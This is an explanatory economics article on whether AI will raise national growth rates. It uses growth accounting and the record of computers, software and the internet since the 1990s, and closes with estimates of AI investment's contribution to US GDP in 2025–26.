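# Will AI raise national growth rates, and who gained from earlier information technology?

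## What does it mean to raise a country's growth rate?

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that a country produces from one year to the next. Statisticians measure it as the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what people and companies produce inside the country in a year, after removing the effect of rising prices. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) reports that U.S. income per person has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. Over that time Americans adopted electric power, the car, the computer and the internet. Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up growth, but economists disagree about how likely that is. Computers, business software and the internet are the obvious comparison, because economists have spent decades measuring how much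 those technologies added to output and who received the income.

Statisticians calculate GDP by summing value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses, to avoid counting the same thing twice. A bakery that spends $1 on flour and sells the loaf for $3 adds $2. If the bakery also pays for a software subscription, the fee lowers its value added and raises the software company's, wherever that company operates.

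GDP can rise because more people are at work, without making the average person richer. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to living standards. Income per person can grow faster than productivity for a while if people work longer hours or more of them take jobs, but hours cannot rise forever. The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson (2026) compares productivity growth to a speed limit for living standards.

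### Splitting growth into its parts

An hour of work can produce more because the worker has more or better equipment. Economists call this capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked. Capital includes software as well as machines and buildings. Output per hour can also rise because the same people and equipment produce more than they did before. This is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

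Robert Solow worked out in 1957 how to separate the two. He wrote output as a level of technology multiplied by some function of capital and labour:

Output = A × F(capital, labour)

Here A stands for TFP. A change in A shifts the whole relationship, so that any given mix of capital and labour produces more. For small changes, the growth of output then splits into a sum, which Karl Whelan (2021), in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, calls the key equation of growth accounting:

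**output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × hours growth) + TFP growth**

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, and the capital share is the rest. Using these shares as weights assumes that firms compete hard. Competing firms buy machines until the last one adds just as much output as it costs, so the capital share indicates how strongly output responds to extra capital. A second assumption, that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, makes the two weights add up to one.

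In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics applied this method to private businesses outside farming. Its first estimates for 2025 imply a capital share of about 0.4. Besides hours, the Bureau counts "labour composition", which rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced, because an hour from a skilled worker is a larger input than an hour from a novice.

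| Source of growth, 2025 | Growth | Weight | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7% | 0.4 | 1.1 points |
| Hours worked | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.2 points |
| Labour composition | 0.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 points |
| TFP | 0.8% | 1 | 0.8 points |

The contributions add up to 2.5 points rather than the measured output growth of 2.6% because of rounding. Leaving out labour composition would attribute its 0.4 points to TFP and overstate TFP growth by half.

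Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the same equation gives the growth of labour productivity, which was 2.2% in 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, labour composition 0.4 and TFP 0.8 (the parts again don't sum exactly because of rounding). The distinction between capital deepening and TFP matters for AI because companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips. That spending can raise output per hour through capital deepening even if nobody has yet found a better way to do anything. Such growth is hard to sustain because each additional machine per worker tends to add less than the one before, and machines wear out. Long-run growth in output per hour depends on TFP.

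TFP is calculated as a leftover, not observed directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses as sources of TFP growth alongside new technology. Errors in measuring capital or labour also end up in TFP, as do failures of the assumption about competition. For government, non-profit institutions and households, statisticians estimate output mainly from what workers are paid, so measured output tends to move with inputs and measured productivity grows little or not at all, even if actual productivity rises. The Bureau therefore leaves these activities out of its business-sector figures. If AI allowed a tax office to handle twice as many cases with the same staff, very little of the gain would show up in either GDP or measured productivity.

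### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

Suppose that a new technology lets a country produce 10% more with the people and equipment it already has, and that companies take ten years to adopt it. During those ten years the economy grows almost one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would. Growth then returns to its old rate, but the country stays permanently 10% richer than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, so the gap between what the country produces and what it would have produced keeps widening.

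A projection for generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images on request, shows what a level effect looks like over time. Alexander Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's budget-modelling group, projects that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth at its peak in 2032. The boost then shrinks as companies run out of profitable new uses, but GDP is still 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI. A small growth effect of less than 0.04 points a year remains, because AI enlarges the industries whose productivity was already rising fastest. Other economists dispute the assumptions behind the sizes of these effects, but most projections show a temporary rise in the growth rate and a permanent rise in the level of GDP.

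Small differences in growth rates matter a good deal if they last. US labour productivity has grown 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, compared with 1.5% in the previous one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Compounded over ten years, output per hour rises 16% at the slower rate and 24% at the faster one. If hours per person are the same in both cases, income per person is about 7% higher after a decade at the faster rate (1.24/1.16 ≈ 1.07), which is the figure Syverson reports.

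If growth falls back to 1.5% in the eleventh year, the gap stays at 7%. If growth holds at 2.2%, the gap reaches 23% after thirty years and 41% after fifty. The two cases are identical for the first ten years, so a decade of good productivity figures cannot by itself show that a country's growth rate has changed permanently.

American productivity growth has sped up before, to nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004 for instance, and then slowed again. Over 150 years the trend has hardly changed. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might be the latest great idea that keeps it at 2% for a while longer. Jones calls this the pessimistic view. The economics blog Conversable Economist considers the same possibility in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). On this view,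 a technology can be enormously valuable without visibly raising growth, because growth would have slowed without it. Nobody can observe that slowdown, so the idea is difficult to test.

### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions produce a single, modest level effect. Economists expect more from a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, and it has three criteria:

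- **Pervasiveness.** Many industries use the technology as an input.
- **Improvement.** The technology has room to get better over a long period.
- **Complementary innovation.** Progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it.

The steam engine and the electric motor are the classic general-purpose technologies, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that semiconductors and computers might be playing the same role when they wrote. Because such a technology keeps improving, one level effect follows another, and growth can stay above its usual rate for much longer than a single wave of adoption would allow. According to Syverson, past booms of this kind raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, which is long for a level effect but still not a permanent rise in the growth rate.

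Four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to meet all three criteria. The systems available in late 2026 carry out long programming tasks with little help, and researchers use AI to predict protein structures and to speed up work on AI itself. In mathematics, Carollo and colleagues cite a result that OpenAI obtained with AI in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But they find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

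The evidence on improvement is the firmest. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, note that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The price of computing power per teraflop also fell more than fiftyfold between 2007, when $349 bought a graphics chip with 0.3 teraflops, and 2024, when $299 bought one with 15.1.

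Pervasiveness is harder to measure. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, and a McKinsey survey that found 88% a few months earlier. The Census sample represents all firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's consists mostly of large corporations, so large companies have probably adopted AI much more widely than small ones. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

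The case that generative AI spurs complementary innovation rests partly on expectation. Many of the examples that Baily and colleagues give are software products close to AI itself, such as chatbots, coding assistants and "agents" that pursue a goal through many steps on their own. Others are further from AI, in robotics, factory maintenance and medical paperwork. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion requires more than new products: research in the industries that use the technology must become more productive. Baily and colleagues think generative AI may do this too, by helping scientists to analyse data, fill gaps in observations and design products, but they describe their evidence as suggestive. This criterion matters most because a technology that makes research more productive is the most likely to have a lasting effect on growth. Even if generative AI qualifies as a general-purpose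 technology, that does not establish how large the gain will be or when it will come.

### Output in a country and income for its people

GDP measures production within a country's borders, whoever owns the factories, offices and servers. Gross national income (GNI) is the sum of the incomes of the country's residents (Eurostat, 2023, *Gross national income (GNI)*). It equals GDP plus the income that residents earn abroad, minus the income that foreigners earn in the country.

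Much of the difference comes from profits. The OECD's *Gross national income* includes interest, dividends and all or part of the retained earnings of foreign-owned companies in cross-border income. A foreign owner's share of a subsidiary's profit therefore counts as foreign income even when the owner leaves the money in the subsidiary.

Suppose a foreign company builds a data centre that adds $10 billion a year to a country's GDP. Local staff earn $1 billion, the local government collects $2 billion in tax on the profit, and the remaining $7 billion belongs to the foreign owner. Ignoring wear on the equipment, GDP rises by $10 billion but GNI by only $3 billion, so GDP alone overstates the gain to residents. In the owner's home country, the $7 billion raises GNI but not GDP. Ireland is the best-known example of a wide gap between the two measures, because the accounts of foreign multinationals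 raise its GDP far above what residents earn.

When a local company pays a foreign AI provider for a service, the fee is an import, so GDP already excludes it and includes only what the company gains beyond the fee. A country can therefore have AI in every office and keep much or little of the benefit, depending on the price its companies pay. GNI is also only a total, so it can rise while most households' incomes stand still if the extra income goes to a few shareholders.

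Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is how much growth AI will bring, and whether it will raise the level of output for a time or raise the growth rate permanently. The second is which countries, and which people within them, will receive the income.

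## How much growth did computers, software and the internet bring?

American businesses had been buying computers for about forty years before US productivity growth clearly increased. Labour productivity grew about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, twice the rate of the previous two decades, but its growth fell to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Economists have had to explain both why the boom came so late and why it stopped.

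### The Solow paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who developed growth accounting, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. US labour productivity grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Companies computerised during the slower period.

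Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the usual explanations. One is that computers made up too small a part of the country's capital to add much to growth. An input that earns 1% of income and grows 20% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to annual output growth. In 1994 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, estimated that computers had an income share of less than 1% between 1980 and 1992 and added 0.21 points a year to output growth of 2.27%. In 2000 they concluded that there had been no puzzle, only unrealistic expectations. The small share explains why computers lifted growth so little in the 1980s, but it does not explain why growth had slowed around 1973, which probably had other causes.

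The official figures were also slow to show the rise in productivity growth. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) reviews the estimates economists had at the time. In early 1997, a year after the boom had begun, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown 0.8% in 1996, so the paradox still appeared to hold. The bureau raised that estimate to 1.9% a year later and to 2.7% by 2007. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, projected in January 1997 that productivity would grow about 1.2% a year over the next decade. By January 2001 it had raised its projection to 2.7%.

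### Where the 1995–2004 boom came from

Economists break down the boom's growth by separating information technology (IT), meaning computer hardware, software and communications equipment, from other capital in the growth accounting equation. When a bank or supermarket buys more computers, its gain counts as capital deepening, while a chip maker that finds a way to make better chips raises its TFP.

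Economists infer chip makers' total factor productivity (TFP) from prices, because computing power can't be counted directly like tonnes of steel. If the price of a chip of given quality falls much faster than input costs would suggest, they conclude that the maker has become more productive. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that computer prices fell nearly 28% a year between 1995 and 1998, and that the contribution of computer hardware to growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year. But prices also fall when a company accepts thinner profit margins, which can look like higher productivity. Semiconductor margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so part of the apparent jump in TFP came from a change in competition.

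*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) has the most convenient estimates because it uses one method for the years before, during and after the boom.

| US businesses outside farming, percentage points a year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour productivity growth** | **1.56** | **3.06** | **1.56** |
| Capital deepening: IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
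| Capital deepening: everything else | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| TFP in making chips, computers, software and communications equipment | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Labour composition | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Cost of installing equipment and how intensively firms use it | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Growth rose by 1.50 percentage points. Companies that used IT contributed 0.37 points of the rise through capital deepening, and companies that made IT contributed 0.36 points through total factor productivity (TFP). TFP in the rest of business contributed 0.77 points, and the remaining changes almost cancelled out. The IT makers' contribution was large for their size. They always accounted for less than 7% of business output, so their TFP must have grown more than 10% a year.

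IT contributed much more to the nine-year productivity boom before 2000 than after it. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) splits the boom at that year. In the first part, productivity growth rose from 1.47% to 2.51% a year, and the use and production of IT explained slightly more than all of the increase. After the dot-com crash, companies cut their IT spending and most analysts expected productivity growth to fall, but it rose to 2.86%. IT's direct contribution to annual growth fell by 0.72 percentage points, while the contribution from TFP in the rest of business rose by 0.81. Jorgenson and colleagues, who measured a broader private economy that includes housing, similarly found that IT accounted for almost 80% of the speed-up in 1995–2000 but only about a quarter of the difference between 2000–05 and the slow years before 1995.

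So the size of IT's effect depends on what caused the TFP growth outside the IT industry. Studies by Susanto Basu and John Fernald, which relate an industry's TFP growth to its earlier growth in IT capital, suggest that it may have been a delayed benefit of the computers that companies bought in the 1990s. But Oliner and colleagues found that the industries whose profits fell most around 2001 tended to make the largest productivity gains afterwards, which suggests that some of the gain came from cutting staff and costs. They also found that an industry's IT capital helped to predict its change in productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000. Some of the boom was probably measurement error. Robert Feenstra and co-authors estimate that mismeasured import and export prices account for about an eighth of the speed-up in labour productivity.

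Counting only IT's direct effects gives a lower estimate of about 0.7 points a year, half of the acceleration. Crediting IT with all the TFP growth in the rest of business, and removing the eighth that was an error, gives about 1.3 points. Over nine years, these rates compound to output per hour 7% to 12% higher than if growth had continued at its earlier pace.

IT also contributed to growth outside the boom years, adding 0.77 percentage points a year before 1995 and 0.64 after 2004. Between 1974 and 2012, the use and production of IT accounted for nearly half of the growth in output per hour. Growth would not necessarily have been half as fast without computers, since companies would have spent the money on other machines and engineers would have worked on other problems. But IT's large share of growth fits Jones's pessimistic view that great inventions merely keep growth from slowing.

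### Why the gains took so long

The Stanford economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989), compared the computer with the electric dynamo, the generator that made commercial electricity possible. Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Someone looking for electricity's effect on productivity in 1900 would have been as disappointed as Solow was with computers, about as long after the key inventions.

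The reason was the way factories were built. A steam-powered factory ran on a single huge engine, with machines stacked on several floors around it and connected by drive belts that all turned at the same speed, according to History News Network. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then spread the machines over one floor, arrange them in the order of the work, and switch off idle ones. But this required a new building and people who knew how to run it, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. Electric motors reached about half of factory power around 1920, some forty years after the first power stations, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

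The comparison makes a delay plausible, but it is only one case, and David chose it knowing how it had turned out. A technology that never raises productivity would also show no gains in the statistics for its first twenty years. Evidence from individual companies is a better test, because companies adopted computers at different times and to different degrees.

In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, when national statistics still showed little gain from computers. Over a single year, firms that added computers raised their output by about as much as the cost of the computers would predict, so their TFP did not change. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms needed those years to reorganise around the machines, for example by changing who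 makes which decisions. Measurement error is another possible explanation, because errors in the records of a firm's computers blur year-to-year comparisons more than long ones. It is also hard to rule out that improving firms buy more computers because they are doing well.

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems are a useful case because installing one forces a company to reorganise. An ERP system puts accounting, purchasing, stock control and payroll on one shared database, so departments that kept their own records have to follow common procedures. Hitt, D. J. Wu and Xiaoge Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, studied American companies that had bought the software from the German supplier SAP. Adopters performed better than other firms on most financial measures, and investors valued them more highly, but their performance and productivity dipped shortly after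 installation. The study had little data on later years. Sinan Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, tried to separate cause from effect by recording when each firm bought its system and when it began to use it. If successful firms simply had money to spend on software, performance should be linked to the purchase. The study found no such link, but it did find a positive link between performance and the start of use. This is reasonably good evidence that the systems themselves helped, at least among firms that got them working.

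This fits the experience of Europe, where companies could buy the same computers but there was no comparable boom. A company has to spend money on reorganisation as well as on machines, and the reorganisation can cost more. Syverson (2022) cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang that $1 of computer hardware and software goes with about $12 of stock-market value. The extra value probably comes from things that firms with many computers also have but that do not appear on their balance sheets, such as trained staff and better procedures.

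### The productivity J-curve

Spending of this kind makes productivity look too low at first and too high later. When a company pays its staff to build an office block, statisticians count the block as output. When it pays staff to redesign its ordering system, statisticians count the wages but usually no output, although the new system will also be useful for years, so output looks too low. Later, when the system is raising sales, statisticians count the extra sales but not the asset that produced them, so productivity looks too high. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the line when measured productivity is plotted over time.

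Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. A new technology arrives. To use it, the economy needs intangible capital, which is productive assets without physical form. In year 1, ten workers stop making goods and redesign the work, producing an asset worth 10 units. In year 2, five workers continue and produce another 5 units. In year 3, everyone goes back to making goods. Each unit of the asset adds 0.2 units of goods a year, starting the year after workers build it. For simplicity, the asset does not wear out.

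| Year | Goods produced | New intangible assets (uncounted) | Goods owed to existing intangible assets | Measured productivity | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 97 | 5 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 103 | 0 | 3 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity is goods divided by the 100 workers. True TFP also counts new intangible assets as output and the services of existing ones as inputs. In year 2, output is 97 + 5 = 102 and inputs are 100 + 2 = 102, so true TFP is 1.00. In year 3 both are 103. True TFP does not change in any year. The economy has only invested and then earned a return, but measured productivity falls by 10% and then grows rapidly for two years. In practice, a useful technology would raise true TFP as well, and the J-curve would be added to that rise.

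The measured growth rate and the measured level can be wrong in opposite directions. In year 2, measured growth is nearly 8%, which is far too fast, while the measured level is still too low. Computer hardware seems to have reached this stage by the mid-2010s, according to Syverson's 2022 figures. Correcting for the intangible capital that went with hardware raises the level of US TFP in 2016 by 3.7%. This understatement had built up over almost fifty years and had recently begun to shrink.

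Including software makes the correction much larger. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that US TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 when the intangible capital linked to both hardware and software is counted. Spread over half a century, that would be about 0.3 percentage points of missed growth a year, which is large compared with measured TFP growth of 0.5% to 1.6% a year.

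The 15.9% estimate depends heavily on stock market values. Syverson's calculation for hardware assumes that each $1 of computer capital corresponds to $10 of market value, and counts the excess as intangible capital. That assumption is reasonable, but the underlying estimate of $12 is imprecise, with a standard error of $4. Syverson also ran the calculation with $5, $3 and $2, which imply less uncounted capital and a smaller correction. Investors may also value a computer-intensive firm more highly because it faces little competition, which benefits shareholders but is not a productive asset.

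The J-curve can also be used to excuse any disappointing technology, because measured output is at first the same whether ten workers redesign a business well or waste the year. Only later output distinguishes the two cases. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, thinks productivity can be understated for well over a decade, and that it is too early to say where AI is on the curve.

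### The internet and broadband

Growth accounting counts servers and network equipment as IT capital, but it cannot isolate what the internet added. *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, by Nina Czernich, Oliver Falck, Tobias Kretschmer and colleagues (2011), is the best-known attempt to do so. It compares 25 rich countries from 1996 to 2007. Simply comparing broadband use with growth would mislead, because people in fast-growing countries can afford more broadband connections. Early broadband ran over telephone lines and television cables that countries had laid for other reasons, so Czernich and colleagues used the reach of those older networks to predict how far broadband could spread in each country. They then related economic growth to the predicted spread instead of the actual one.

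One study found that 10 more broadband subscriptions per 100 people raised the growth of GDP per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points a year. In a separate estimate, GDP per person was 2.7% to 3.9% higher after a country introduced broadband than before.

The first result is hard to take at face value. The United States added roughly 20 broadband subscriptions per 100 people between 2000 and 2007, which by this estimate should have raised its growth by 2 or 3 points a year. American income per person would then have hardly grown without broadband. Productivity growth also slowed in the middle of that period. The method assumes that old telephone and cable networks affected growth after 1996 only through broadband, but countries with dense networks were probably better placed to use computers and mobile phones too, and it is difficult to separate these influences with only 25 countries.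 The estimate of a one-time gain of around 3% is more plausible, and eleven years of data could not show a permanent rise in the growth rate anyway.

### Why the boom ended

American businesses would have produced $3 trillion, or 24%, more in 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, according to *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016). The 2008 financial crisis cannot be the main reason for the slowdown, which began about three years earlier.

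Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2004 that much of the boom came from one-time gains. Companies could connect to the internet for the first time only once, they had spent heavily to protect their systems against date errors in the year 2000, and they gained less from each further increase in computer speed. Fernald takes a similar view and calls the slowdown a return to normal. By the mid-2000s, retailers and their suppliers had already used IT to cut stocks, waste and staff. The boom was a large level effect rather than a growth effect.

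The industry figures support this. Wholesale and retail trade, which had gained a lot from IT, reduced overall TFP growth after 2004, and about two-thirds of all industries slowed down. In the table above, TFP growth outside the IT industry fell from 0.90 to 0.06 points a year. IT's direct contribution fell by more than half, partly because manufacturing moved abroad. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel calculated that the share of business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and chips had dropped more than 70% from its 2000 peak.

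Those three nevertheless disagreed with Gordon about the future. In 2013 they found that chips were still improving quickly and that the official price index probably understated the improvement. They projected productivity growth of about 1.8% a year, with a reasonable chance of 2.25% or more. Growth stayed at about 1.5% for the rest of the decade, which so far supports Gordon's view.

The other explanation is that part of the slowdown was a measurement error. Smartphones, search engines and social networks spread widely after 2004, many of them free to use, and official statistics may have missed their value. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf tested this idea. They pointed out that the statistics had always missed some output, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had worsened.

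- **Equipment prices.** Statisticians understate how fast IT equipment improves, and for some equipment the error has grown. But by then the United States made much less of this equipment, so the error mattered less for its GDP. Correcting it adds more to growth in 1995–2004 than afterwards, which makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger.
- **Free services.** Someone who spends an evening on Facebook pays mainly with time. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf compare this with watching television or playing football with one's children, which people enjoy but which GDP has never included. Counting the advertising that pays for the services would add very little to growth.
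- **The shift to services.** Output is hard to measure in industries such as health care, and these industries have grown. But keeping every industry at its 1987 share of the economy leaves the slowdown almost unchanged, and well-measured industries such as manufacturing slowed down too.

Improvements in internet access and online shopping that the statistics missed added only about 0.05 percentage points a year more to growth after 2004 than before. All the corrections together make the labour productivity slowdown slightly worse and change the TFP slowdown only a little. Profit shifting, which moves some American output into other countries' accounts, also causes errors. There is a strong case that mismeasurement is not the main explanation for the slowdown, but it covers only market output. People may have gained a lot from free services, and productivity figures would not include those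 gains.

Counting the intangible investment missing from the national accounts does not raise measured growth after 2000 either. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Sichel put the missing investment at about $1 trillion a year in 2000–03, nearly as much as the business investment that statisticians did count. But Oliner and colleagues found that intangible investment was sluggish after 2000, so including it raises growth in the late 1990s and lowers it in the following years.

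Growth can recover after a slowdown. During electrification, productivity also grew quickly for about a decade, slowed, and then sped up again, and Syverson, in *Will history repeat itself?* (2013), found that the computer era had followed a similar path up to 2012. The parallel is little help in predicting when growth will change. In early 2007, when the slowdown had already started, Jorgenson and colleagues projected productivity growth of 2.5% a year for the next decade and saw little evidence that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return.

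## Is AI raising growth already?

AI can add to a country's growth in two ways. Companies' spending on data centres and chips counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, whether or not the equipment turns out to be useful. AI may also raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. In the United States, spending has risen very sharply since 2024, but the evidence that AI has raised productivity is much weaker.

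Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $400 billion on data centres this year and the same amount next year, the spending keeps GDP at its new level but adds nothing to next year's growth. Productivity gains from using AI could continue after the construction boom ends.

### How an imported chip enters GDP

Besides adding up the value added of every business, statisticians calculate GDP by adding up what buyers spend, and the two totals should agree:

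GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because the other items in the formula include foreign goods. When an American family buys a car made in Japan, the price counts as consumer spending but isn't part of American output, so it has to be taken out. This does not mean that buying from abroad lowers American output.

AI hardware works in much the same way. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and plants in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to put into service. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack itself, and most of the rest goes on buildings, power and cooling. If the rack comes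 from Mexico and American firms do all the other work, the purchase enters the accounts like this:

| $ million | Investment | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Buildings, power and cooling | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| **Total** | **+4.5** | **−3.0** | **+1.5** |

Investment rises by three times as much as GDP, so looking at investment alone overstates how much AI is driving the economy. Looking at trade alone gives the opposite impression, that imports are holding the economy back.

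The accounts can also understate AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy point out that statisticians may mistake an imported server for a part used up in production. They would then subtract the import without adding the investment, and measured GDP would be too low by the full price of the server. Nvidia also does most of its design work in the United States but is paid for it through the price of chips made abroad. American GDP should include that work as an export of services, and it will be too low if the accounts record only part of it.

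### The third quarter of 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) initially estimated that U.S. GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% between July and September 2026. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* that business investment rose at a rate of nearly 13%, the fastest since the rebound from the pandemic in 2020, led by computers and related equipment. Trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth, partly because of imported chips. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), judged that AI investment made a big contribution before subtracting imports and a more modest one after. The biggest change from the previous quarter was that companies added more to their stocks of unsold goods.

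A month later the bureau raised its estimate by 0.9 points to 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Higher investment and consumer spending explained most of the change. Software accounted for much of the extra investment, mainly because the bureau had received new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). If companies spend the same number of dollars on software and it turns out to be cheaper than statisticians thought, they must have bought more of it. Growth in GDP before adjusting for inflation rose by only 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision came from lower estimated prices.

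In the same release, spending by American consumers and businesses, excluding inventories, rose at a rate of 5.8%, a figure that supporters of the AI boom like to quote. Economists use this measure to judge the strength of demand because it leaves out trade and inventories, which jump around from quarter to quarter. But it counts imported servers, which GDP subtracts, so an AI boom raises it more than it raises GDP.

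One quarter is also weak evidence of a trend. A 4.3% annual rate means the economy grew about 1.1% in three months. The annual rate was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, then 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026. Over the full year to September, growth was about 2.3%. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports a forecast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

### How much growth remains after subtracting imports

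Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, Gizmodo reports. The estimates differ mainly because Furman's figure does not subtract imports. Hatzius explained, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that most AI equipment comes from abroad.

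Carpinelli and colleagues reach an estimate between the two. They start with the same category of investment as Furman, then subtract imports of technology products.

| 2025 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in computers, annual rate | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Contribution of technology investment to GDP growth, after imports | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
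| Contribution of consumer spending to GDP growth | 0.4 points | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

In the first quarter, technology investment would have contributed more than one percentage point to growth if imports were not subtracted. Server imports nearly doubled in the first nine months from a year earlier, and most came from Mexico and Vietnam. Carpinelli and colleagues put technology's share of growth over the nine months at around 20%, though the share calculated from their quarterly figures is closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed about four times as much as technology.

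Their estimate is probably too high as a measure of AI alone, because it includes all business software. Companies spend about three times as much on software as on computers, and they were buying payroll and accounting programs long before generative AI. Taking out ordinary software would leave mostly hardware, which is mostly imported, so the result would move towards Hatzius's estimate of zero.

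Goldman Sachs has also published a higher estimate, that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, or about 0.3 points of growth a year. Its analysts reached this figure by adjusting companies' revenues for price rises, foreign sales and imported inputs. According to Fortune (2025), they thought the official statistics had captured only $45 billion of it, or 0.1 points a year. So "basically zero" is a reasonable description of the official figures, but the true contribution may have been a few tenths of a point. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disagrees with the zero estimate, which it describes as perhaps the consensus among sophisticated observers.

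AI spending seems unlikely to have been the main source of growth in 2025, because the economy grew more slowly than in 2024. Quartz reports the bureau's early 2026 estimates of 2.1% growth in 2025 and 2.8% in 2024.

None of these figures measures how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Builders and electricians who work on data centres would otherwise have worked on something else, and investors would have put at least some of the money elsewhere. The boom has also made some goods more expensive for everyone. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that prices of memory chips and some other inputs have risen enough to raise headline inflation. An accounting contribution of 0.3 points could therefore overstate AI's true effect on growth.

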